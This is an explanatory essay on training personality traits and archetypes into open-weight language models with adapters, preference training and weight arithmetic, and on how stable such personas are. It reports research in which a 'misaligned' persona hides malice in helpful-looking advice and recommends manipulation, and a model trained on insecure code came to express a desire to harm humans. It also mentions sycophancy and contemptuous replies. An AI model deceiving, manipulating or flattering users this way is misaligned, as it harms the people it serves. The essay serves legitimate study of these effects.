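# Training labelled personalities into the weights of language models, and what this shows about how stable their character is

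## What it means to train a personality into a model's weights

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A chatbot writes its answers by repeating that calculation for each small piece of text, or token. The calculation depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads one of these open-weight models can alter it. Researchers have done this to train labelled personalities into chat models. They pick a label such as "sarcastic", "loving" or "highly neurotic", adjust the weights until the model's replies fit the label, and then test what else changed and whether the new character lasts. Such a character is usually called a persona, meaning the manner, stated values and self-description that a model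 presents in its replies.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta with eight billion weights, "Where can I buy steroids?" The original model replied that it couldn't help with that. The researchers then trained a separate copy for each of several characters, and the copies answered the same question differently. The sarcastic copy said the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and mentioned legal supplements that require no "shady dealers". The poetic copy talked about rivers carving stone, and the caring copy gently suggested healthier approaches. The casual copy was "not really comfortable" helping and advised talking to a healthcare professional first. The protective copy brought up legitimate medical uses and offered information on legal alternatives.

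Maiya and colleagues count all of these replies as refusals and conclude that the training changed manner rather than content. That seems right about the refusal itself, but less clearly so about the rest of the reply, since the original model only refused, while several of the trained copies also gave advice.

### Prompts, activations and weights

Someone who wants the sarcastic answer can intervene in three places. The easiest is the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies. The operator of a chat service can put a standing instruction (a system prompt), such as "be sarcastic", at the front of every conversation. This changes nothing inside the model. The instruction is just more text, and other text in the conversation can counteract it, including a message from a user who wants the act to stop.

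Activations are the temporary numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers for every token. In activation steering, a researcher records these numbers while the model gives sarcastic replies and again while it gives plain ones, then subtracts the plain average from the sarcastic one to get a difference, $v$. Replacing the model's current activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ as it writes pushes its replies toward sarcasm, more strongly for a larger $\alpha$. The weights don't change, so the old manner returns once the researcher stops adding $v$. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, demonstrated this kind of control publicly in 2024. It amplified one internal feature of a Claude model, and for a day the public could talk to a chatbot that kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge, even when asked for a love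 story.

Changing the weights is different because the change is there before any conversation begins. The prompt can be empty, and nobody has to add anything while the model runs. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from his course on post-training, ranks the three methods in the order given here, by increasing effect and increasing effort, and remarks that prompting "gets shockingly far, but not stable". (Lambert is also one of the four people who wrote *Open Character Training*, so his ranking is not a second, independent opinion on the method.)

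### Where the default persona comes from

A model's weights get their values in two stages, both described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the family that includes Llama 3.1 8B. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text, using 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3 model. In post-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer.

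A base model, which has only been through pretraining, has no default character. It continues whatever text it is given. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model is asked for the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions on the web tend to come in lists. But continuing a text well often requires keeping track of the people in it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a base model the opening of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued it with him writing a lukewarm reference. To do this, a model needs some working representation of what each character wants, and pretraining produces such representations for a very large number of real people and fictional characters.

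Post-training then favours one of the characters the model can play. Anthropic proposed in late 2021 that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". In early 2022, OpenAI showed how to build one by training a model on chat sessions that people had written, hiring 40 contractors to rank the model's replies, and training it further on the rankings. The three adjectives leave much of the character undefined. As Understanding AI points out, an actor hired to play this assistant would not know whether to sound robotic or sarcastic. Developers have been adding detail ever since, and the result is the default persona, the character that a released chat model shows when nobody asks for another.

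There is some evidence about what the part is made of. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three chat models play 275 roles, recorded the activations, and looked for the main line along which the roles differed. In all three models it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, with the default persona close to the second extreme. They then computed the direction from the average role to the default persona and added it to the activations of two base models, which had never had any chat training. When these models completed the phrase "My job is to", they now more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and their self-descriptions moved toward words like "friendly" and "kind". So the helpful assistant seems to descend largely from helpful human characters that were in the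 model already, with later additions such as the knowledge of being an AI. Marks and colleagues generalise this into the view that post-training selects and refines a persona, though they say they are unsure how complete an account it is. (Whether to call the result role-play is a further question.)

Training a new labelled personality into a model modifies a character the model already has. The experiments in *Open Character Training* all begin from post-trained models, so a "sarcastic" Llama is a helpful-assistant Llama modified by further training.

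### Why laboratories shape character, and what open weights add

Companies have learned that users care about a model's personality and that a bad one can do damage. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, partly on the basis of users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. When it retired GPT-4o in August, users protested so strongly that it restored the model for paying users about 24 hours later. Lambert cites both episodes as evidence that developers now engineer personality on purpose. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had added "character training" to Claude 3 to encourage traits like curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. There is also a safety argument for such training, because a model with a settled character may cope better with situations that the rules don't cover. Still, Anthropic's *persona selection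 model*, a short companion to the essay by Marks and colleagues, says that human-like behaviour appears by default and that the company would not know how to train it away.

AI laboratories have disclosed little about how they train personalities into their models, and outsiders can question a closed model but cannot inspect its weights before and after a change. They can do both with an open-weight model. Meta released Llama 3 in pretrained and post-trained versions, so researchers can compare the two or start from either. Maiya and colleagues published their code, training data and trained characters, with restricted access to the risky characters, so other groups can run new tests on the same characters. However, all the models in that study have fewer than ten billion weights, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, and a larger model might not take on a personality in the same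 way.

### Fine-tuning, preference training and adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The trainer supplies a question and the reply the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of that reply more probable. To teach sarcasm, one example might pair "Will it rain today?" with "No, those black clouds are purely decorative." A few thousand such pairs will shift the model's manner. But SFT data contains only replies to imitate, so nothing in it marks the ordinary, earnest answer as wrong.

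Preference training supplies the missing contrast. Each example holds one question and two replies, of which the trainer has marked one as better. For the weather question the chosen reply could be the one about decorative clouds, and the rejected reply "Yes, rain is likely this afternoon." The older way to use such pairs was to train a second model that scores replies and then to optimise the first model against those scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the second model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

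$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} - \log\frac{\pi(r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(c)$ and $\pi(r)$ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and the rejected reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the same probabilities under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The term in brackets grows when the chosen reply has gained more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one has. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the starting model. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

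The two weather replies describe the same clouds and differ mostly in tone, so DPO will reinforce tone. It will also reinforce any other difference between the two sets of replies, such as length or how directly they answer. This is one reason a model trained on a personality can change in ways nobody asked for.

Training every weight is expensive and leaves the researcher with a full-sized model for each personality. Most of the work on personas avoids this with an adapter, a small trained addition to the model's weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the standard kind, low-rank adaptation. A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, $W_0$, that turns one list of activations into another. LoRA leaves $W_0$ frozen and learns a correction, so that the model computes with

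$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension is the rank, $r$.

A square matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. At rank 64, $B$ has 4,096 × 64 entries and $A$ has 64 × 4,096, for a total of 524,288, or about 3% of the original. At rank 1, the adapter is a single column and a single row, with 8,192 entries. It then responds to only one pattern in the incoming activations and adds only one pattern to the output, in proportion to how strongly the first is present. A model contains many such matrices, and each one that the researcher wants to change gets its own $B$ and $A$.

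Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide, although they tested this on tasks such as turning questions into database queries, not on personality. Maiya and colleagues used rank 64, first with DPO and then with SFT. At any rank, the correction $BA$ is added to the original weights. $B$ starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. After training, the researcher can subtract $BA$ to get the original model back, swap in another character's adapter, or multiply $BA$ by a number to apply it more or less strongly.

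### Traits and archetypes

The labels themselves come in two sorts. A trait is one dimension of behaviour on which a model can score high or low. Most researchers who want traits borrow the Big Five from the study of human personality:

- openness: inventive and curious, as against attached to routine
- conscientiousness: organised and reliable, as against careless
- extraversion: outgoing, as against reserved
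- agreeableness: kind and cooperative, as against hostile
- neuroticism: anxious and easily upset, as against calm

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) gives the usual justification for using the Big Five, which is that psychologists have found the same five factors across different questionnaires, observers and languages. That evidence comes from humans, so researchers would have to show separately that a model's behaviour varies along the same five dimensions. The Big Five also give experimenters a shared vocabulary, and *PERSONA* (2026) includes a table describing how each pole of each trait should appear in a model's replies. *Personality Vector* (2025) fine-tuned models on dialogues written to express particular Big Five traits.

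An archetype is a character that combines many traits. Maiya and colleagues trained eleven, including a loving assistant, a sycophantic one, and a misaligned one that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. Their remorseful assistant is timid, apologises too much, plays down its skills and keeps seeking reassurance. In Big Five terms, it is at least high in neuroticism, and probably also low in extraversion and somewhat agreeable. If the trained model does worse at some task, researchers can't tell from the label alone which trait was responsible.

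*Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of how personas affect safety, uses 25 personas of increasing complexity. Ten change one Big Five trait and hold the other four at a moderate level, ten combine several traits, and five are archetypes from the psychology of malevolent personalities. Big Five scores alone do not fully specify a character, since two of the archetypes, the Machiavellian and the narcissist, have identical profiles in the study's design. Only the wording and the sample replies distinguish them, with strategic manipulation for the Machiavellian and self-aggrandisement for the narcissist.

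Two models trained to be "sarcastic" may have been trained towards quite different personalities. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* treats "sarcastic" as a single trait, alongside "angry" and "assertive". In *Open Character Training*, the label refers to an assistant who is also witty, pokes holes in nonsense and deflects bad questions. The description used in training is therefore a better guide to the target than the label.

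### Three meanings of a stable character

Calling a trained character stable can mean that it persists despite instructions to act differently, over a long conversation, or through further training. Evidence for one kind of stability is weak evidence for the others, because each involves a different pressure on the character.

An instruction can openly tell a model to abandon its trained character, and one reply is enough to test whether it does. Maiya and colleagues added sentences to their prompts telling the model to drop any role-play and respond as its real self, then checked whether the replies still showed the trained character.

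A model's personality can change over a long conversation without anyone asking it to. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes persona drift as a gradual movement away from the personality the provider specified, and cites earlier work that found it in a Llama 2 model within eight rounds of talking to itself. Lu and colleagues found that default personas also drift in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, but much less in coding. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant persona.

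Further training changes the weights, including those that carry the character, even when the new data doesn't mention character. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the model then expressed a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. If narrow training on code can change a default persona this way, when that persona is the product of a company's entire post-training, a personality added with one small adapter may be no harder to dislodge.

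## Choosing a personality label and training it in

To train a label such as "humorous" into a model, researchers have to turn it into a description, use the description to produce example replies, and then adjust the weights to make such replies more probable. They make choices at each step, so two groups that start from the same label can end up training different characters.

### Choosing the label

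Maiya and colleagues picked their eleven archetypes by hand. Most are styles of speaking, such as the poetic and the nonchalant assistant, but three concern values: the loving assistant, the misaligned assistant and the "flourishing" assistant, which tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. Archetypes suit a developer who wants one particular assistant, but they are less useful for comparing characters, since it's unclear what the opposite of a poetic assistant would be.

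Each Big Five trait has an opposite. *Personality Vector* fine-tuned a model for each trait and kept the difference between the new weights and the old ones. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues (2026) trained ten adapters per model, an amplifier to raise each of the five traits and a suppressor to lower it. They did this for six models with 4 to 32 billion weights, some well above the ten-billion limit of *Open Character Training*, but they ran their full set of tests only on Llama 3.1 8B.

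A much longer list of labels comes from a project that trained 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. Its results are provisional, because the write-up, *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), is an unreviewed draft that marks several experiments as pending. The project took 100 of its labels from a list of adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published in 1992, with twenty for each of five personality factors. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, which documents an earlier round on a smaller model, explains the choice. Psychologists already knew which of Goldberg's adjectives go together in people, so the researchers could check whether the trained adapters grouped in the same way. The adjectives for emotional stability are unevenly split, with six for the calm pole and fourteen for the anxious one, and this factor was the least reliable in every test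 of the earlier round.

The other 34 labels are adjectives from a lexicon of 2,818 personality words. The project grouped the words by meaning, drew 40, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write a character description for each. The model could refuse a word, and it rejected six as passing states rather than dispositions. According to *Building the zoo*, the project's account of how it made the adapters, these refusals were the only quality check on the words.

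Training a model on "organised" differs from training it on conscientiousness, the factor to which "organised" belongs. The 134-adapter project at first represented each factor only as an average over adjectives, as *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* points out, so it later trained ten adapters directly on the factor descriptions that Baines and colleagues had used. The averaged adjectives had failed to raise conscientiousness properly, and the project had blamed a lack of room, because the original model already scored 5.7 out of 7. But the adapter trained on the whole factor closed 35% of the remaining gap, so there had been room, and the problem was either the adjectives or averaging them.

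### From ten statements to preference pairs

Both of these later projects adapted the method of Maiya and colleagues, which starts with a constitution of about ten statements. The statements are in the first person so that a model can take on the role directly. One in the humorous constitution begins, "Even when discussing serious or complex topics, I find thoughtful ways to introduce levity". Anthropic's earlier constitutions instead gave a model instructions for choosing between two replies, and dealt more with content than with manner. Maiya and colleagues arrived at their published statements partly by trial and error, revising them after seeing how early trained models behaved.

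Next, the researchers needed user messages for the character to react to. For each statement, they wrote five messages by hand and had Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, write 45 more, for about 500 messages per constitution. The humorous set includes "How are you feeling today?" and a request for song lyrics about lost love in the big city. They combined these messages with LIMA, a public set of general prompts, and found that the tailored messages greatly reduced the number of examples the model needed.

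Maiya and colleagues then used a second model as the teacher: GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it replies. They put all ten statements into its system prompt, told it that these traits shaped its identity and drives, and told it not to disclose or comment on them. They also began its reasoning with a sentence about wanting the response to fit its character traits, and the model continued from there. It took on the characters more readily when the prompt gave the assistant a name and described it as new.

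The student, the model that will receive the new personality, answers the same messages with no such instructions. The teacher's reply becomes the chosen one and the student's the rejected one. In an invented example for the statement about levity, a user asks how a will works. The student replies that a will is a legal document stating who receives your property when you die. The teacher replies that a will is your last chance to decide who gets the good saucepans, and that you should sign it in front of witnesses, since you won't be around to take questions.

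Before training, the researchers delete the system prompt and the teacher's reasoning, keeping only the user's message and the two replies. The student therefore learns to give the same kind of reply as the teacher without needing the system prompt. The paper calls this stage distillation.

The training objective is DPO with two additions. DPO alone optimizes only the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected replies, which a model can widen while making both less probable, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls faster. The first addition, with a weight of 0.1, directly rewards the model for making the chosen reply more probable. The second penalizes the model at every token for moving too far from the starting model's predictions. The main settings for this stage and the next are as follows.

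| | Distillation | Introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Method | DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$ | SFT, one pass over the data |
| Data | teacher and student replies to the same messages | 12,000 transcripts that the student produced itself |
| Average size | about 6 million tokens | about 8 million tokens |
| Adapter | rank 64, $\alpha = 128$ | rank 64, $\alpha = 128$ |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 |

LoRA implementations usually multiply the correction $BA$ by $\alpha$ divided by the rank, so here the model computes with $W_0 + 2BA$. The paper prints the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, as $5^{-5}$ for both stages, presumably meaning $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The settings are the same for all eleven characters and all three students (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

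Distillation alone can leave gaps. Maiya and colleagues asked the humorous Llama for a haiku. The original model had written about snow and moonlight on a lake, and the distilled copy wrote about snowflakes and "Winter's gentle kiss", which isn't any funnier. (This is one poem from each version, though the researchers say that the original model wrote very similar haiku whenever they asked again.)

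### Self-reflection and self-conversation

The second stage, introspection, uses text that the distilled student writes about itself. The researchers put the constitution back into the system prompt, add a line saying that the assistant is in a reflective mood, and give it ten writing tasks. These include a letter to an older version of itself, a diary entry for future versions to read, and a long encyclopedia-style biography. The student answers each task a thousand times, producing 10,000 self-reflections. A humorous student's biography might build on the statement about levity by mentioning a fondness for explaining tax law through sandwiches (again an invented example), a detail that follows from the constitution but doesn't appear in it. In a published example, the nonchalant Llama reinterpreted its name as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and credited itself with eight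 guiding principles, including an easy-going nature.

The student also holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers swap the two roles after every turn, so that the model always writes as the assistant, and stop after ten turns. Many shorter conversations lacked invention, and longer ones tended to become too obscure to follow. The system prompt gives both copies complete freedom in half of the conversations and invites them to reflect in the other half. The conversations vary much more in style than the reflections do, which matters because a model trained on its own repetitive text tends to write with less and less variety.

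Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts produces another adapter. The researchers drop the system prompt from the reflections but keep a short one in the conversations, which explains that the "user" is another copy of the same model. They then merge the adapters from the two stages into one. When asked for a haiku after this training, the Llama model trained to be humorous wrote one that began "My thoughts are popcorn".

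Other results give better evidence than the haiku that the second stage contributes something. Maiya and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of replies for coherence, and it preferred the fully trained copy to the distilled one 77% of the time for Llama, 75% for Qwen and 88% for Gemma. The full copies also kept to their characters better under pressure. However, the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also been the teacher. The full copies had also trained on about 8 million more tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether introspection itself helped or whether any further training in character would have done as well. The researchers leave this open and suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective text.

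The second stage also has a drawback. When asked how to assert control in a relationship, the fully trained misaligned Llama openly recommended manipulation, guilt and withholding affection. The researchers found that the distilled copy more often manipulated people subtly, but also reverted more often to being the ordinary helpful assistant.

### When one model writes both replies

In this recipe the chosen replies come from GLM and the rejected ones from the student, so DPO reinforces GLM's own habits of length, phrasing and layout along with the jokes. As a rough picture, write $t$ for the difference that the trait makes to a reply and $g$ for the difference between GLM's habits and the student's. The lesson for an amplifier is then

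$$t + g$$

and the lesson for the matching suppressor is

$$-t + g.$$

The trait changes sign but $g$ doesn't, so both adapters push the student toward writing like GLM, and they are no longer opposites. (Styles don't really add up like numbers, but the problem is the same.)

Baines and colleagues removed most of $g$ by having the teacher write the rejected reply too. They report that this gave a cleaner direction of change, reduced the correlations between traits, and helped amplifiers and suppressors move a trait in opposite directions. A probable disadvantage is that training works less directly against the student's existing habits. In the original recipe, the rejected reply is what the student tends to write, whereas one from the teacher may be a reply the student would hardly ever have given.

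They also simplified the constitutions. Each one takes a definition from the Big Five and states that the assistant is high, or low, on one trait and does not vary on the other four. They had tried highly tailored constitutions, but found that the plain ones worked best in combination with the teacher's pairs. When they replaced the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, with DeepSeek-V3.2, the adapters behaved in essentially the same way, so the trained traits don't seem to be specific to how one teacher portrays, say, neuroticism. However, two modern chat models may portray it in the same way.

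Their other addition was a control adapter, trained through the same pipeline as the rest but with instructions in its constitution not to vary on any of the five traits. If the neuroticism amplifier and the control adapter both make a model apologise more, the apologies may come from the procedure and have little to do with neuroticism. The control is imperfect, because the teacher has to act out an assistant that never varies, and the student may learn that evenness as a trait. The researchers suspect something like this, since the control adapter did change the model's behaviour.

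The 134-adapter project built its controls differently. Its teacher, again GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen and rejected replies in a single call, with the rejected one coming from a character at the opposite pole. All the adapters were trained on replies to the same 445 prompts and started from the same random numbers, so any difference between two of them would come from the replies. The project then trained 100 control adapters after swapping the chosen and rejected replies in half of each trait's pairs. These were trained on the same text as the real adapters, but with no consistent preference to learn. For another 100, the project left the pairs intact but labelled each set with the wrong adjective, to test whether a pattern follows the training data or the names. Neither control involves a neutral character, so both avoid the difficulty that Baines and colleagues ran into. But they can't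 show what consistent training toward a bland assistant would do, and the neutral constitution is better for that.

The project also had to decide how much of each stage to keep, and a different choice would give a different persona from the same label and data. *Personality in weight space*, the project's companion site, describes the final persona as the whole of the first adapter plus a quarter of the second.

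Preference pairs can also serve a purpose other than teaching the trait. In *FATE-5* (2026), the label is a profile of five continuous scores, and a separate network converts the profile into a soft prompt, a series of learned numbers that stands in front of the text in place of written instructions. This controlled the traits well but made the writing less natural. The researchers therefore had the model write several candidate utterances for each profile and topic, and scored each one by

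$$\text{naturalness} - \lambda \times \text{distance from the requested profile}.$$

They built preference pairs from the scored candidates and trained an adapter on them with DPO. The soft prompt still produces the personality, and the adapter restores the fluency lost by using the prompt. The second term of the score is meant to stop this training from erasing the trait, and a larger $\lambda$ protects the trait more strongly.

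### Plain supervised fine-tuning

A simpler approach is to collect text in which the trait already shows and train the model to imitate it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for this purpose, BIG5-CHAT, which contains 100,000 dialogues written to express high or low levels of the Big Five. They wanted to base the dialogues on how real people write. To do so, they trained a model on Facebook posts by people whose Big Five scores were known, and used it to influence the word choices of a larger model as it wrote the dialogues. Supervised fine-tuning on the dialogues for high extraversion, say, then gives an extraverted model. (They also tried DPO.)

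This method ties the label more closely to evidence about people than a constitution does. With a constitution, a teacher such as GLM can only act out what it has learned to associate with the word "extraverted", which may be a caricature. But an extravert's post to friends is a poor guide to how an extraverted assistant should explain a tax form. The model also picks up the dialogues' other features, including their subjects and casual tone.

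The model can also generate its own training examples. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a model answers instructions under a system prompt that describes the trait, and an adapter then learns to produce those answers without the system prompt. Training takes 250 to 800 steps, usually with four examples per step. The trained model can't pick up a second model's habits this way, but it also can't learn to portray the character better than the original model does when prompted.

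The same paper gives a reason not to judge SFT by how well the model fits its training text. The researchers trained two adapters to make Qwen2.5-1.5B talk like a pirate, a rank-8 LoRA adapter with 9.2 million trained parameters and a much smaller kind with 0.04 million. One adapter did better at predicting the teacher's answers token by token, but the other did better when the researchers scored new answers that the models wrote themselves. When a model predicts the teacher's next word, it is given all the teacher's earlier words, which already contain much of the pirate voice. In a real conversation, the model has to start and maintain the voice itself. The researchers therefore compare methods on generated text.

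### What weight training has to offer beyond a prompt

Training in a personality takes much more work than typing "be extraverted" into a system prompt, and it doesn't reliably produce a stronger personality. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and vector injection (a form of activation steering) on four models. Few-shot prompting, which puts several sample replies before the conversation, beat supervised fine-tuning at expressing traits in open-ended text. Prompting gave them little control over a trait's intensity, while vector injection gave finer control but slightly reduced quality. *PERSONA* reports a similar result for activation methods. Its vectors, which need no training, scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, against 9.61 for supervised fine-tuning.

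Li, Liu and colleagues had found, by contrast, that training on BIG5-CHAT worked better than prompting. But they measured personality with questionnaires, and a model can learn to answer those like an extravert without writing like one. The 2025 comparison is more relevant to open-ended replies, but its evidence is about plain SFT, so it doesn't show how few-shot prompting would compare with a recipe that uses contrasting pairs and introspection.

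A prompt can already produce the character on request, so the most obvious reason to train it in is that it then appears without a request. Maiya and colleagues also found their trained characters harder to talk out of their roles than prompted ones. Developers can also scale an adapter and add it to other adapters, which gives them some of the control over intensity that prompting lacks.

The trained characters may write better, too. In the coherence comparison, the judge preferred the trained Llama to a prompted one 89% of the time, and the trained Qwen 93% of the time. For Gemma it was only 57%, little better than chance. Maiya and colleagues think this is because Gemma exaggerates a prompted character less than the other two do. So the advantage over prompting depends on how well the model plays a prompted character, and it might shrink further with stronger models.

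The same judge preferred the trained copies to activation-steered ones by wide margins on all three models. The same training settings worked for all three, but the researchers had to tune the steering strength by hand, to 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, to get similar replies. Training costs more up front. The 134-adapter project puts the introspection stage alone at about $15 per trait, or roughly $2,000 for all 134.

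### A label for a model that has never heard of AI

These recipes assume that the student has already learned something about what the label means and what an assistant is. Baines and colleagues tested how far the method depends on this by applying it to TimeCapsuleLM, a model trained only on text from before 1930. Text from that period describes careless and anxious people, but not chatbots or multiple-choice benchmarks. When the researchers asked the model, with no adapter applied, how to stay composed with a deadline the next day, its answer recommended "thinking calmly and seriously of death".

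The pipeline failed when they ran it unchanged. The constitution for low conscientiousness had described an AI assistant that scores low on self-efficacy, so they rewrote it as the self-portrait of "a correspondent of the year 1928" who is flexible, spontaneous and doubtful of his own competence. They also reworded the user messages to suit the period, so "How do I stop missing deadlines at work?" became a question about failing to meet time limits in one's employment. They instructed the teacher to leave out computers, apps, modern slang and anything else that did not exist by 1928, but to keep the everyday situation and the trait each question was meant to bring out.

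The researchers also had to change the tests. They told the judging model not to mark down old-fashioned prose as incoherent. They had to drop the multiple-choice tests because the scoring program looked for the letters A to D and the model being tested answered in digits.

Only some of the adapters shifted the intended trait, and the model wrote less coherently than modern ones. The adapter meant to suppress conscientiousness clearly had an effect. When asked how to resist returning to a distracting place or habit, the model without the adapter recommended finding a competing attraction; a gambler, for example, could take up hunting and fishing. With the adapter at one and a half times its trained strength, the answer was a first-person complaint that distraction was irritating and that comfort came before anything else. At double strength, the whole answer was "by not going back."

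Putting comfort first fits the definition of low conscientiousness, which stresses immediate experience over discipline. The irritation fits less well, and looks more like low agreeableness or high neuroticism. It's hard to say how much of this is due to the label, because the student was weaker than the modern models and the researchers had changed the constitution, the messages and the teacher's instructions at once. The teacher was also a modern model imitating 1928, so some of what the student learned may have been a present-day idea of how people wrote then.

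## Making a trait stronger, reversing it and combining it with others

Researchers strengthened the 1928 correspondent's adapter by multiplication, without further training. Once they have a weight change that produces a trait, they can use the same kind of arithmetic to strengthen or weaken the trait and, less successfully, to reverse it or combine it with others.

### The arithmetic

*Personality Vector* uses the simplest version. The researchers take the weights of a model trained on a trait, $\theta_p$, and subtract the weights it started from, $\theta_0$:

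$$v = \theta_p - \theta_0$$

The result, $v$, is the personality vector, a list with one small number for every weight in the model. They then make a new model with the rule

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale. A scale of 0 gives the starting model and a scale of 1 gives the trained one. Suppose training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.53. Its entry in the vector is 0.03, so the weight becomes 0.515 at a scale of 0.5, 0.56 at a scale of 2 and 0.47 at a scale of −1. To combine two traits, the researchers add both vectors, each with its own scale. An adapter already is such a difference, so nobody has to subtract anything to obtain it.

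The arithmetic takes little compute. *Personality Vector* trained each vector in about 40 minutes on two graphics processors, then made 200 models at different scales from ten vectors without further training.

It's less obvious why it should work, since a language model's output is not a linear function of its weights. But any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance. Write $T(\theta)$ for a model's score on some trait. For two vectors $v_a$ and $v_b$ with scales $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the score is approximately

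$$T(\theta_0) + \alpha\, g \cdot v_a + \beta\, g \cdot v_b + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 v_a^\top H v_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 v_b^\top H v_b + \alpha\beta\, v_a^\top H v_b\right]$$

Here $g$ is the sensitivity of the score to each weight, and $H$ is how those sensitivities change as the weights move. If the vectors are small, the terms in brackets hardly matter. Then doubling a scale doubles its effect, a negative scale reverses the effect, and the effects of two vectors add. But the bracketed terms grow with the square of the scale, so the approximation gets worse as the scales increase.

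Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so the effects may be approximately linear, but only experiments can show whether the changes are small enough. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that persona changes are approximately linear under certain assumptions, but the proof concerns activations and doesn't carry over to weights. Whatever the model, scores must also flatten at some point, because no reply can score above 5 on a five-point scale.

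### One trait at different strengths

*Personality Vector* trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait, using the BIG5-CHAT dialogues. Each model answered a 44-item personality questionnaire in its own words, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores after adding each vector at a scale of 1, which recovers the trained model, and after subtracting it.

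| Trait | Starting model | High vector added | Low vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

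Agreeableness started at 4.24 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it had more room to fall than to rise. Training raised it to 4.69 or lowered it to 1.33. When the researchers multiplied each vector by factors from 0.1 to 2.0, the score ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. For comparison, they tested a method that adjusts individual neurons, and its scores ranged only from 3.0 to 4.2.

Across the traits, the correlation between scale and score was above 0.9, but the relation was not linear. The low-agreeableness vector lowered the score by 2.91 points between scales of 0 and 1, and by at most about 0.2 points more at larger scales. The score was already close to its minimum, so it could barely fall further even though the replies became harsher. At a scale of 1, the model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goal. At a scale of 2, it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game" and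 that it would throw the reader away like trash.

Lack of room doesn't explain the small drop in neuroticism, though. It started at 2.57, and training for low neuroticism lowered it only to 2.20, about a quarter of the way to the bottom of the scale. Training for low agreeableness had covered 90% of the corresponding distance. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), the draft write-up of the 134-adapter project, reports a similar result for Qwen3.5-4B. It gives the effects of ten adapters trained on whole personality factors as shares of the available room. The adapter for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, used only 10% of it, while those for high extraversion, agreeableness and intellect (roughly, openness) used between 60% and 68%.

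Two models trained by quite different methods were both hard to make calmer. My guess is that post-training had already made them about as calm as the training examples, but neither project tested this.

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues provide broader evidence that scaling works. In six models, each adapter moved its trait "largely monotonically with scale", meaning a larger scale generally produced more of the trait, though not in equal steps.

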